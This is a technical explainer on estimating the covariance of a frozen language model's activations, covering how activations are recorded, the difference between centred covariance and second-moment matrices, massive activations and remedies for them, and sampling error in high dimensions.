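# Estimating the Covariance of a Language Model's Activations from Fixed Prompts, Without Training

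## Activations and their covariance

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. To make each prediction, it computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every piece of the text at every stage of the computation. The covariance matrix of the activations is a table of how these numbers vary together as the model reads text. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record its activations and, with enough of them, compute this table. The model reads a fixed set of texts that the researcher picked beforehand, and its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change (researchers call such a model *frozen*).

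Researchers use activation covariance matrices to estimate how many directions a layer actually uses, look for components that vary together, flag inputs that produce unusual activations, and search for the direction associated with a concept.

### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token and, in some designs, adds another for its position in the text. The model then keeps updating each token's vector, which is called the *residual stream* and has d entries. In the seven models that *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers, d ranges from 2,304 to 8,192.

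The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, write one layer as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention block has added its part. Follow this back to the start and the stream at any depth equals the token's first vector plus everything that the blocks have written since.

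The attention block moves information between tokens using several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors per token, called the query, key and value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. It divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights. This average is the attention-head output *before* the output projection. The head multiplies it by a fourth matrix, the output projection, to get a vector with d entries. This vector is the output *after* the projection, and the head adds it to the stream. The distinction matters for any covariance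 between heads, because the heads' outputs share the same d coordinates only after the projection.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It uses a matrix to map the stream vector to a higher dimension, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to map the result back to the original dimension. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding maps the stream to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

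In most current models, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), each block normalises its own input but nothing normalises the stream itself. The block takes a copy of the vector, in many designs subtracts the average of its entries, and rescales it to a standard length. (This average is over the entries of a single vector and is unrelated to the mean over tokens used in a covariance.) Since every block adds to the stream, the stream tends to grow. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) gives the average length of the stream's vectors at five layers of three openly available models. From the first of these layers to the last, it rose by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Covariances scale with the square of length, so if Llama's activations were only stretched 8.8-fold, their covariances would grow 77-fold. Differences in raw variance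 between layers can therefore easily be mostly differences in scale.

### Mean, covariance and correlation

Suppose a researcher has recorded n activations x₁, …, xₙ at one place in the network, each with d entries. The mean m is their average, entry by entry. The covariance matrix is

S = (1/(n−1)) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

Each term of the sum is a d-by-d matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is the deviation of the activation's coordinate j from its mean, multiplied by the deviation of coordinate k from its mean. Averaging these matrices gives the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. The divisor is n−1 because the activations lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by n would slightly understate the spread. Plenty of code divides by n anyway, which makes no practical difference once n reaches the thousands.

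The table is large. At d = 4,096 it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and sampling noise reaches every one of them.

Dividing each entry S_jk by the standard deviations of coordinates j and k gives the correlation matrix, R_jk = S_jk / √(S_jj S_kk), whose entries lie between −1 and 1. This discards the scale of the coordinates, which helps when a few have enormous variance but is a drawback when the scale itself is of interest.

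### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

If an activation has only two coordinates, with variances 5 and 2 and covariance 2, then S has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Multiplying S by the vector (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is 6 times (2, 1). A nonzero vector that a matrix only scales is an *eigenvector* of that matrix, and the scaling factor, here 6, is its *eigenvalue*. The vector (1, −2) is also an eigenvector of S, with eigenvalue 1, because multiplying it by S leaves it unchanged.

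Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the activations along the corresponding eigenvector. In the example, the variance is 6 along the direction (2, 1), more than either coordinate has alone, and 1 along the perpendicular direction (1, −2). These add up to 7, as the variances of the original coordinates did, but 86% of the total is now on one axis. The full list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the *spectrum*. The effective rank summarizes it as a single number, an approximate count of the directions with substantial variance.

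In this example the correlation is 0.63, and the leading eigenvector is along (1, 1) for the correlation matrix but along (2, 1) for the covariance matrix. Neither is wrong, but a paper that reports "the main direction" of a layer should state which matrix it came from.

All of this also applies to covariance matrices estimated from samples. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, an explainer on neural network activations, Feucht (2026) drew 800 random points from a distribution whose true covariance matrix has the rows (0.9, −0.8) and (−0.8, 3.5). The sample covariance matrix had the rows (0.947, −0.875) and (−0.875, 3.435). Its off-diagonal entry is about 9% too large in magnitude, but its eigenvalues, 3.71 and 0.67, almost match the true values of 3.73 and 0.67. Estimation is harder in thousands of dimensions than in this example, which has 800 points in only two dimensions.

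### Leaving out the mean

The *second-moment matrix*, M = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, is computed like the covariance but without subtracting the mean from each activation. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) shows that when both matrices use the divisor n, the covariance equals M − mmᵀ, so they differ by a term that depends only on the mean m.

The second-moment matrix, which is computed without subtracting the mean, differs more from the covariance matrix the farther the mean activation is from zero. Consider five tokens with the activations (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 3), (10, −3) and (10, 0), whose mean is (10, 0). Their covariance matrix has variances of 0.5 and 4.5 and no covariance, so its leading direction is the second coordinate, which carries 90% of the variance. Their second-moment matrix has 100.4 and 3.6 on its diagonal. Its leading direction is the first coordinate,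 with 97% of the total, because the mean lies along that coordinate. Someone who read this matrix as a covariance would wrongly conclude that the tokens vary almost entirely in the first coordinate.

The same mistake is easy to make with real activations. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre the data before every measurement they report, because earlier work had found that a few dimensions dominate similarity scores while contributing little to what the model does. Some of these dimensions contain *massive activations*, which are rare values many times the usual size. These values stay roughly constant across inputs, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* notes, so they can account for most of a vector's length while adding little variance.

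*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that skipping the centring changes a similarity score between two tasks' matrices by at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂), where ε is the squared length of a task's mean divided by the Frobenius norm of its covariance matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This bound is useful only when the mean is small relative to the spread. For the five tokens above, ε is about 28. If both tasks had an ε that large, the bound would be over 100, which is uninformative because the score cannot exceed 1.

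The second-moment matrix M is the right matrix for calculating how much a layer's output would shift if its weights changed by Δ. The average squared shift is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ΔMΔᵀ. Centring the activations first would give the wrong answer, because the weights multiply the whole activation, not just its deviation from the mean. But because M includes the mean, it is a mistake to read it as a description of how activations vary.

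### Older uses, and a loose word

Earlier papers show how the word "covariance" became loose. Martens and Grosse's *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) paired second-moment matrices of each layer's activations with matching matrices of gradients to approximate, with little compute, the curvature that guides training. It appended a constant 1 to every activation, so the last column of the activation matrix holds the mean, and a reader could recover the true covariance from it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Lee, Lee and colleagues, used a centred covariance. For image classifiers that were already trained, it computed the mean of the internal features for each class and one shared covariance around those means, then flagged images that lay far from every class. *Locating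 and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng and colleagues, changed single facts in a language model by adjusting one weight matrix, and used the inverse of a second-moment matrix to keep the edit from disturbing other facts. It estimated the second-moment matrix from 100,000 activations that the unchanged model produced on Wikipedia text. A later result in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) supports using the inverse. Replacing it with the identity matrix still brought the new answer to rank five where the edit was meant to apply, but pushed it up seventy times as far everywhere else.

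Two of these three lines of work never subtract a mean, and later papers have kept their terminology. Meng and colleagues call the same matrix "uncentered covariance" in their main text and "second moment statistics" in an appendix. *An Adaptive Method Stabilizing Activations for Enhanced Generalization* (2025) calls the uncentred matrix from 2015 the covariance of the activations, with no qualifier. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* that their matrix is strictly a second moment, and that they call it a covariance "for brevity". Only the formula reliably shows which matrix a paper uses. If no mean is subtracted, it is a second-moment matrix, even if the title calls it a covariance.

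### Three matrices with one name

The word also covers tables with quite different rows and columns.

The discussion so far has treated each coordinate separately. The researcher fixes one site in the network, collects activations from many tokens, and computes their d-by-d covariance matrix, in which each row corresponds to a coordinate. This matrix describes the shape of the cloud of activations.

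A *head-by-head* matrix has one row and one column per attention head. One version subtracts each head's mean from its output after the projection. The entry for heads r and s is then the average dot product of their centered outputs over many tokens. Because the attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, the entries add up to the block's total variance. Suppose a block has two heads, each with variance 4, and the entry between them is −3. The block's total variance is 4 + 4 − 3 − 3 = 2, less than that of either head, because the heads largely cancel each other. The two heads' separate covariance matrices are not enough to detect this cancellation.

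A *token-by-token* matrix describes a single prompt. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) takes the hidden states of one prompt at one layer, subtracts their average over the token positions, and computes a matrix with a row and a column for each position. The parts of a multiple-choice question (the context and each answer option) show up as blocks in this matrix. If the coordinate matrix is computed from the same centred tokens, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor, so any measure of how concentrated the spectrum is gives the same value for both. Their eigenvectors differ, running over positions in the token-by-token matrix and over coordinates in the other. Once the coordinate matrix pools many prompts, the eigenvalues need not match, so one paper can report a low-rank layer and another a high-rank one without contradiction.

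### Whose covariance it is

Every estimate of activation covariance is specific to a set of weights, a site in the model, a set of prompts and a choice of token positions, and changing any of these produces a different matrix. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* is unusually exact about these choices. It takes activations from the residual stream after the whole block, not from the contribution of one block, and it leaves out instruction-tuned versions of its models on the grounds that such tuning changes how a model follows a prompt.

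Token position is the easiest of the four to overlook. Many models put the same marker at the start of every text, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same whatever follows. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that, across eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B, the first position's vector had a length of about 593 through the middle layers, with no variation between prompts. This was about fourteen times the typical length at later positions. The covariance matrix for the first position alone is therefore all zeros, while its second-moment matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue of about 350,000.

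Pooling activations across positions makes the problem worse. In prompts of 100 tokens, a first-position vector fourteen times the usual length supplies about two thirds of the trace of the second-moment matrix. Centring does not remove its effect, because the vector is the same in every prompt but differs from those at other positions. Roughly two thirds of the pooled variance still lies along one direction. A researcher can drop the first position, which happens automatically when a method reads only a prompt's last token, as in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which detects harmful prompts without training a detector. Another option is to keep the positions separate. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) estimates a mean and second moment for each layer and position, which requires many texts. Its texts came from an artificial grammar that could supply 33 million sentences.

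## Choosing the prompts and recording the activations

To compute an activation covariance matrix, a researcher first chooses the texts, the site in the network and the token positions. The researcher then runs the frozen model and adds up the activations as the model produces them.

### General text or task prompts

To describe a layer in general, researchers use a large sample of ordinary text. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, recorded one million activations per layer. They took documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, cut them at 1,024 tokens, ran them through the model, and kept the activations at random positions. Each activation was therefore computed with its real preceding context. Drawing positions at random also spreads the sample over many documents, which helps because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional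 Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used ten million activations per site.

Task prompts give a smaller and narrower sample. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 240 texts for most models in its work on refusal and moral judgement. Whatever the prompts have in common goes into the mean and drops out of the covariance. If every prompt is an English arithmetic question with the same wording, the covariance will have almost no variance along the directions that separate English from French, even if the layer has such directions. So if the covariance from task prompts is low-dimensional, that may be due more to the prompts than to the layer.

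### Where in the layer to record

Residual stream activations are usually recorded at the output of a whole layer, before the next normalisation. Software can return activations from the wrong place without warning. Liu and Han note that a widely used library returns GPT-2's last hidden state after the final normalisation, so they replaced it with the raw output. The difference can be large. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the leading eigenvector of the covariance in the small model Pythia-160M held 64% of the variance before the final normalisation and 6% after it.

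For attention heads, the choice is between the output before the projection and the output after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of a layer's 32 heads produces 128 numbers before the projection and 4,096 after it. Recording the short vectors loses nothing. If z_r is the output of head r before the projection and W_r is that head's part of the projection matrix, the output afterwards is W_r z_r, and

Cov(W_r z_r, W_s z_s) = W_r Cov(z_r, z_s) W_sᵀ

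so the larger matrix follows from the smaller one. The two still describe different things. The projection stretches some directions and shrinks others, and Wang and colleagues found that this compresses the attention block's output into fewer effective dimensions than the heads' concatenated outputs have.

Some models, such as OLMo-3, normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson summed the contributions of the embedding, heads and MLP blocks along one direction without this normalisation and got 3.05 times the true value. Multiplying each contribution by the normalisation's scale factor at that token brought the ratio to 0.9999. Head outputs that were three times too large would have variances about nine times too large.

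### Vector, length or symbol

A researcher can also keep only the length of each head's output, as some work on synergy between heads does. This gives one number per head and token, so the covariance matrix for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B has about a million entries. But it loses the direction of each output. If two heads write opposite vectors whenever they are active, their outputs cancel in the residual stream while their lengths rise and fall together. The covariance of the lengths is then positive, although the covariance of the vectors is negative.

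The researcher can keep even less of each activation by sorting the activations into, say, 256 clusters and recording only the cluster number as a discrete symbol. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so their covariance is meaningless. The researcher can instead compute P(a, b) − P(a)P(b) for a symbol a at one site and a symbol b at another, which is the covariance of the two yes-or-no variables "a occurred" and "b occurred". An extreme activation then counts no more than any other, but all variation within a cluster is lost, and 256 symbols at each site make 65,536 pairs to estimate.

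### Which tokens

Studies of how a model will respond often use the activation at the last token of the prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) chose this token in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* because the activation there reflects the full system and user text but none of the response. Their models were fine-tuned, but the reason applies to any model.

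In a chat model, the last token of a prompt is usually a marker from the chat template, the fixed text around each user's message, so the token is the same in every prompt and only the context before it differs. Reblitz-Richardson compared positions using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. This form of effective rank equals d when all d eigenvalues are the same and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. At the marker where the model's computation determines whether it refuses, the ratio was between 9 and 15 in four models. On the request itself, in the same texts and at the same layer, it was between 27 and 97 in the three models where it was measured. Recording only the marker would therefore make the layer's activations appear to occupy a much narrower space than they do.

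With 240 prompts of 100 tokens each, using all tokens instead of one per prompt increases the sample from 240 activations to 24,000. The real gain is smaller because activations at neighbouring tokens are similar. Using all tokens also adds variation between positions to the covariance matrix, which may not be of interest.

Two models given the same prompt will write different responses, so if the activations come from generated tokens, a difference between the models' covariances may reflect only the difference in text. The researcher can avoid this by generating the responses once, saving them, and running every model on the saved text.

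### The trace of the chat template

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) found in *DMDINTEL* that the template leaves a strong trace in every token's activation. They fine-tuned three models to classify short texts and ranked the input words by importance to the answer. To remove the trace, they ran the template with no text in it, took the activation just before where the text would start, and subtracted it from every token's activation.

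The subtraction helped a little. On product reviews, leaving it out lowered the share of important words that the method recovered by two to four percentage points, for example from 75% to 71% for Mistral on positive reviews. On hate speech and fake news the drop was one point at most. (GPT-4.1 had chosen the important words.)

*DMDINTEL* fits a linear map from each token's activation to the next without centring the data, so a constant vector in the activations affects the fit. Subtracting the same vector b from every activation doesn't change the centred covariance, because the mean also falls by b. With the divisor n, the second-moment matrix becomes S + (m − b)(m − b)ᵀ, where S is the covariance and m is the original mean. This is close to S if b is close to m, and equals S if b = m.

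The template matters for a centred covariance when the sample mixes several templates. Suppose that half of the prompts use one template and half use another, which shifts every activation by a fixed vector δ. The pooled covariance then contains an extra term δδᵀ/4 that comes from the templates, not the texts. Subtracting each template's own empty-prompt vector removes this term if the shift is constant. Subtracting each template's own mean removes it even if the shift isn't constant, but also removes real differences between the texts if the two templates carried different kinds of text.

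### Adding up the activations

There is no need to store the activations. The computer can process them in batches and keep only the count n, the mean m and a matrix C of summed products of deviations:

```
n = 0, m = 0, C = 0
for each batch of k activations:
    b = mean of the batch
    B = sum of (x − b)(x − b)ᵀ over the batch
    δ = b − m
    C = C + B + (n·k / (n + k)) · δδᵀ
    m = m + (k / (n + k)) · δ
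    n = n + k
S = C / (n − 1)
```

The term with δδᵀ accounts for the gap between the batch's mean and the mean so far. If a single coordinate has the values 1 and 3 in one batch and 8 and 10 in the next, then n = 2, m = 2 and C = 2 after the first batch. In the second batch, b = 9 and B = 2, so δ = 7 and C becomes 2 + 2 + 1·49 = 53. This equals the sum of the four values' squared deviations from their mean, 5.5. The same step merges the results from two machines. Batches often contain filler tokens that pad short texts to the length of the longest, and the researcher has to leave these out.

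A simpler method adds up x and xxᵀ and subtracts the mean's contribution at the end. In single precision, this fails when a coordinate has a large mean and a small variance. If a coordinate has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 0.1, its second moment is 1,000,000.01, and the variance is the 0.01 at the end. Single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases the variance. Double precision avoids the problem, and the batch update above mostly avoids it because it subtracts a mean before multiplying.

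The model usually runs in 16-bit precision. The largest float16 number is 65,504, so squaring any value of 256 or more overflows, and the activations need to be converted before any multiplication. The bfloat16 format can hold larger numbers but is coarser, with a spacing of 4 for numbers just below 1,000, and no later step can recover the precision lost to this rounding. Delisle and Tan ran most of their models in float16 and computed the covariance in double precision.

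### What it costs to store

One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes 134 MB in double precision, regardless of the number of tokens. Separate matrices for all 32 layers take 4.3 GB. By contrast, ten million saved activations from a single layer would take 82 GB even in 16-bit precision. Liu and Han cite the more extreme case of Gemma Scope, which needed about 20 pebibytes of saved activations to train hundreds of sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild each activation from a few learned directions).

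A single matrix for all heads in all layers is much larger. The heads of one layer have 4,096 coordinates in total before the projection, so 32 layers have 131,072. The matrix has 17.2 billion entries and takes about 69 GB in single precision, or 137 GB in double. It is symmetric, so storing one half is enough.

### Massive activations

At a few tokens, a few coordinates of the stream take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the stream, and they persist through the middle layers because later blocks mostly add much smaller amounts. One or a few late blocks then cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks (two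 per layer), they appear at block 14 and vanish at blocks 70 and 72. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer.

These massive activations come mainly from the MLP. For each affected coordinate, the MLP's output is close to λ(s·h)², where h is the token's normalised activation, λ is a large constant for that coordinate, and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. A token whose activation aligns with s therefore gets huge values in all of these coordinates, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token's activation almost always aligns with s. Because the first token attends only to itself, attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its activation towards s. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but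 rarely in later positions. Full stops and newlines sometimes produce them too.

In Llama-3.2-3B, first-token activations had fourteen times the usual norm and accounted for about two thirds of the pooled variance. Larger outliers account for nearly all of it. If 0.8% of the tokens lie 100 times as far from the rest as an ordinary token lies from the mean, they add 0.008 × 0.992 × 100², or about 79 times the ordinary variance, and their direction accounts for 99% of the total. Delisle and Tan found that the leading direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, its share rose from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth and stayed above 85% for the next five.

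The variances of single coordinates understate the problem, because the affected coordinates vary together. Reblitz-Richardson found one coordinate with 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and one with 59% in Qwen2.5-7B. The participation ratios were 1.5 and 1.0, and a ratio of 1.5 means that a single direction has at least two thirds of the variance.

This also inflates any score based on explained variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but did not explain 33% of the variance outside the leading direction.

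The models' predictions depend on the direction. When Delisle and Tan set every token's value along it to the overall average, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), however, reports that deleting the highest-variance directions is harmless as long as the mean is kept. The two results may be compatible, because keeping the mean preserves a huge value that is nearly the same at every token, as that paper describes, but removes one that occurs only at the first token. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its loss stayed at 2.60 when each token was instead given the average for its position in the sequence. Qwen's fit less well, since its loss still rose to 4.44.

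The model depends on this direction, but the direction carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan used it to predict how uncertain each of eight models was about the next token, and it accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation. The full activations accounted for at least 62%.

### Remedies

Dropping the first position is the simplest remedy, and it does not always work. This table gives the percentage of variance along the leading direction in Delisle and Tan's middle-layer activations, from texts of up to 128 tokens:

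| Model | All tokens | First position dropped | All special tokens dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

This works in Llama only if each text starts with the beginning-of-sequence token. Without it, later tokens presumably also have massive activations.

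Text length also matters, because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer texts. In Pythia-160M, the leading direction's share was 88% with texts of 128 tokens, 67% with 512, and 33% with 2,049.

A norm filter drops tokens based on the length of their activations instead of their position. Delisle and Tan dropped every activation in Qwen3-8B that was longer than ten times the median. At layer 18 this removed 0.8% of the activations, about one in each 128-token text, and cut the leading direction's share from 99.1% to 2.5%. Cutoffs of five and twenty times the median gave the same result there. But at layer 30 the cutoff of twenty removed nothing and left the share at 75%, so the cutoff needs to be checked at each layer.

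Delisle and Tan also compared the norm filter with three other treatments. *Unit norm* centres each activation and divides it by its length. *Coordinate normalisation* also subtracts the average of the vector's own entries first. *Whitening* rescales the principal directions towards equal variance. The comparison was about preparing data for sparse autoencoders, not about estimating a covariance, so it is only indirect evidence here. The table gives the percentage of variance outside the leading direction that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, with lower numbers better:

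| Treatment | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 22.1 | 32.3 | 19.8 |
| Unit norm | 13.8 | 22.2 | – | – |
| Coordinate normalisation | 13.8 | 22.2 | 47.4 | 19.5 |
| Norm filter | 7,687 | 185 | 25,329 | 2,427 |
| Whitening | 13.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Leading direction set aside | 13.3 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 19.5 |

The norm filter's errors are very large because its autoencoders were trained without massive activations and then had to reconstruct some. On ordinary tokens, it did about as well as the other methods, except in Qwen, where its error was 34%, compared with 28% with no treatment. A covariance matrix estimated from filtered activations describes ordinary tokens well, but any distance computed from it will put the first token of every text extremely far away.

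Whitening did best in Qwen, but it cannot repair a covariance matrix because it is computed from one, and fully whitened data always have identity covariance. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Delisle and Tan added one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. In Qwen, all directions other than the leading one together have about 0.1% of the variance, so nearly all of their eigenvalues are far below this constant and the directions stay small. The method therefore mostly shrank the leading direction, and setting that direction aside gave almost the same result.

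Scaling each activation to unit norm stops any one token from dominating the covariance matrix, but it also removes information about length. Liu and Han scale the activations before centring them. Their search for interpretable directions converged on 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers with this step and on 2 without it.

Using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance raised Reblitz-Richardson's participation ratios from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. It also raised the ratio from 43 to 94 in OLMo-3, where no coordinate had more than 1.4% of the variance, so the choice of matrix affects the ratio even when no coordinate dominates the variance.

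*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) instead clips the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations. The outliers also inflate the standard deviation, which weakens the clipping. If 1% of tokens have the value A in a coordinate and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about A/10, and clipping lowers the outliers only to about 0.3A. The problem was milder in that paper's sample, where the highest-variance coordinate had 9% of the variance on average and 17% at most.

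Some models hardly need a remedy for very large activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation at each block's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved predictions.

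## Turning the samples into a stable matrix

The running sums give a matrix S from as few as two activations. The number of activations, the number of coordinates in each, and how independent the activations are of one another determine how closely S matches the covariance of the model's activations over unlimited text of the same kind.

### Fewer activations than coordinates

S is a sum of n terms, one per activation, and each term has variance only along that activation's deviation from the mean. The n deviations add up to zero, so any n − 1 of them determine the last. S therefore has variance in at most n − 1 independent directions. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, at least 4,096 − 499 = 3,597 eigenvalues of S are exactly zero, whatever the activations are.

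These zeros come from the small sample, not from the model, since the activation for a 501st prompt would almost certainly differ from the mean in some of the empty directions. The zeros also leave S without an inverse, which several methods need. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the mean in units of the usual variation in each direction. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection when the covariance was estimated from 60 data points, and adds that the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for a missing inverse, may itself worsen detection. The pseudoinverse gives empty directions no weight, so an activation that differs from the mean only in those directions gets a distance of zero.

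The nonzero eigenvalues are wrong too. Suppose the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. The estimated total variance is about right, at 4,096, but it is spread over only 499 eigenvalues, so they average 8.2.

Their range follows from a short argument. Put the activations in a matrix X with 500 rows and 4,096 columns, and ignore the mean. The eigenvalues of S are s²/500, where s stands for the singular values of X. The largest s is the greatest length that uᵀX can have when u is a vector of length 1, and the smallest s is the least. For any one u, uᵀX is a list of 4,096 independent noise values, so its length is close to √4,096 = 64. Choosing u freely in 500 dimensions can add or remove about √500 = 22.4. The singular values therefore run from about 41.6 to 86.4, and s²/500 runs from about 3.5 to 14.9. In general the range is

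(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

These are the edges of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which the spectrum of pure noise approaches as d and n grow in a fixed ratio. For 4,096 coordinates they are:

| Independent activations | Zero eigenvalues | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,597 | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.009 | 3.6 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.65 |
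| 500,000 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

With 5,000 activations, S has an inverse, but it is inaccurate. An eigenvalue of 0.009 in S becomes 111 in the inverse, where the true value is 1. For Gaussian data, the inverse is too large on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), which is 5.5 here. Dividing by that factor corrects the average but does not change the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. *Covariance shrinkage for cosmological inference with Sellentin-Heavens-type likelihoods* (2026) makes the same point about covariances estimated from simulations of the universe.

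Real layers also have strong directions, which survive small samples better. Suppose the true variance is ℓ along one direction and 1 along all the others, and write γ for d/n. If ℓ is below 1 + √γ, the direction leaves no visible trace in the sample's spectrum. Above that, the largest sample eigenvalue is about ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), and the squared cosine between the sample's leading eigenvector and the true direction is about

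(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

With 500 activations the threshold is 3.9. A direction with a true variance of 10 produces a sample eigenvalue of 19, and the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.69 with the true one. With a variance of 100, the eigenvalue is 108 and the cosine is 0.96. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to locate a very strong direction, but not to estimate anything that depends on the small eigenvalues.

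Summary numbers shift as well. For independent Gaussian activations, the participation ratio r̂ of the sample follows roughly 1/r̂ = 1/r + 1/n, where r is the true ratio. Pure noise in 4,096 dimensions has a ratio of 4,096, but 500 activations give about 446. With 240 activations, a true ratio of 160 comes out near 96, while a true ratio of 15 comes out near 14. (Entropy estimates for attention heads saturate at small samples too.)

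### Tokens from one text

The table above counts independent activations, but tokens from one text are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, and a text usually keeps the same language, topic and style throughout. Wang and colleagues shuffle activations before training sparse autoencoders for this reason. Shuffling does not change the covariance estimate, because S is a sum and does not depend on the order of its terms.

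The usual correction replaces n with an effective sample size. Let ρ_τ be the correlation between the activations at two tokens τ positions apart, along one direction. For an estimate of the variance along that direction,

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_τ²)

where the sum runs over τ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The square appears because a variance averages squared deviations, and if two Gaussian values have correlation ρ, their squares have correlation ρ². Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and falls by the same factor with each further token. The sum is then 0.81/(1 − 0.81) = 4.26, the denominator is 9.53, and 10,000 tokens are worth about 1,050 independent ones. For the mean, the formula has ρ_τ in place of ρ_τ², and the same tokens are worth only about 526.

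Text can be more redundant than this example, because some of the correlation between its tokens lasts through the whole text. Suppose a component that is constant within each text accounts for a fraction f of the variance along a direction, and the rest is independent from token to token. A text of T tokens then gives as much information about that variance as T/(1 + (T − 1)f²) independent activations. With f = 0.3, a text of 1,024 tokens is equivalent to about 11 independent activations. This is already close to the limit of 1/f² for a text of any length, so improving the estimate much further requires more texts.

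*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (November 2026) measured these correlations in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It used 500 texts, subtracted the average activation at each position, and took the cosine between the last token's activation and the one τ tokens earlier. In the shallowest layers, the correlation died away within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it settled on a plateau that lasted through the whole text. Subtracting each text's own mean removed the plateau. In Gemma 2 2B, shuffling the tokens within each text removed the decay but kept the plateau. The plateau therefore reflects something all tokens in a text share, like f in the formula above. It grew with depth, so the same number of tokens should provide fewer independent activations in a deep layer than in a shallow one.

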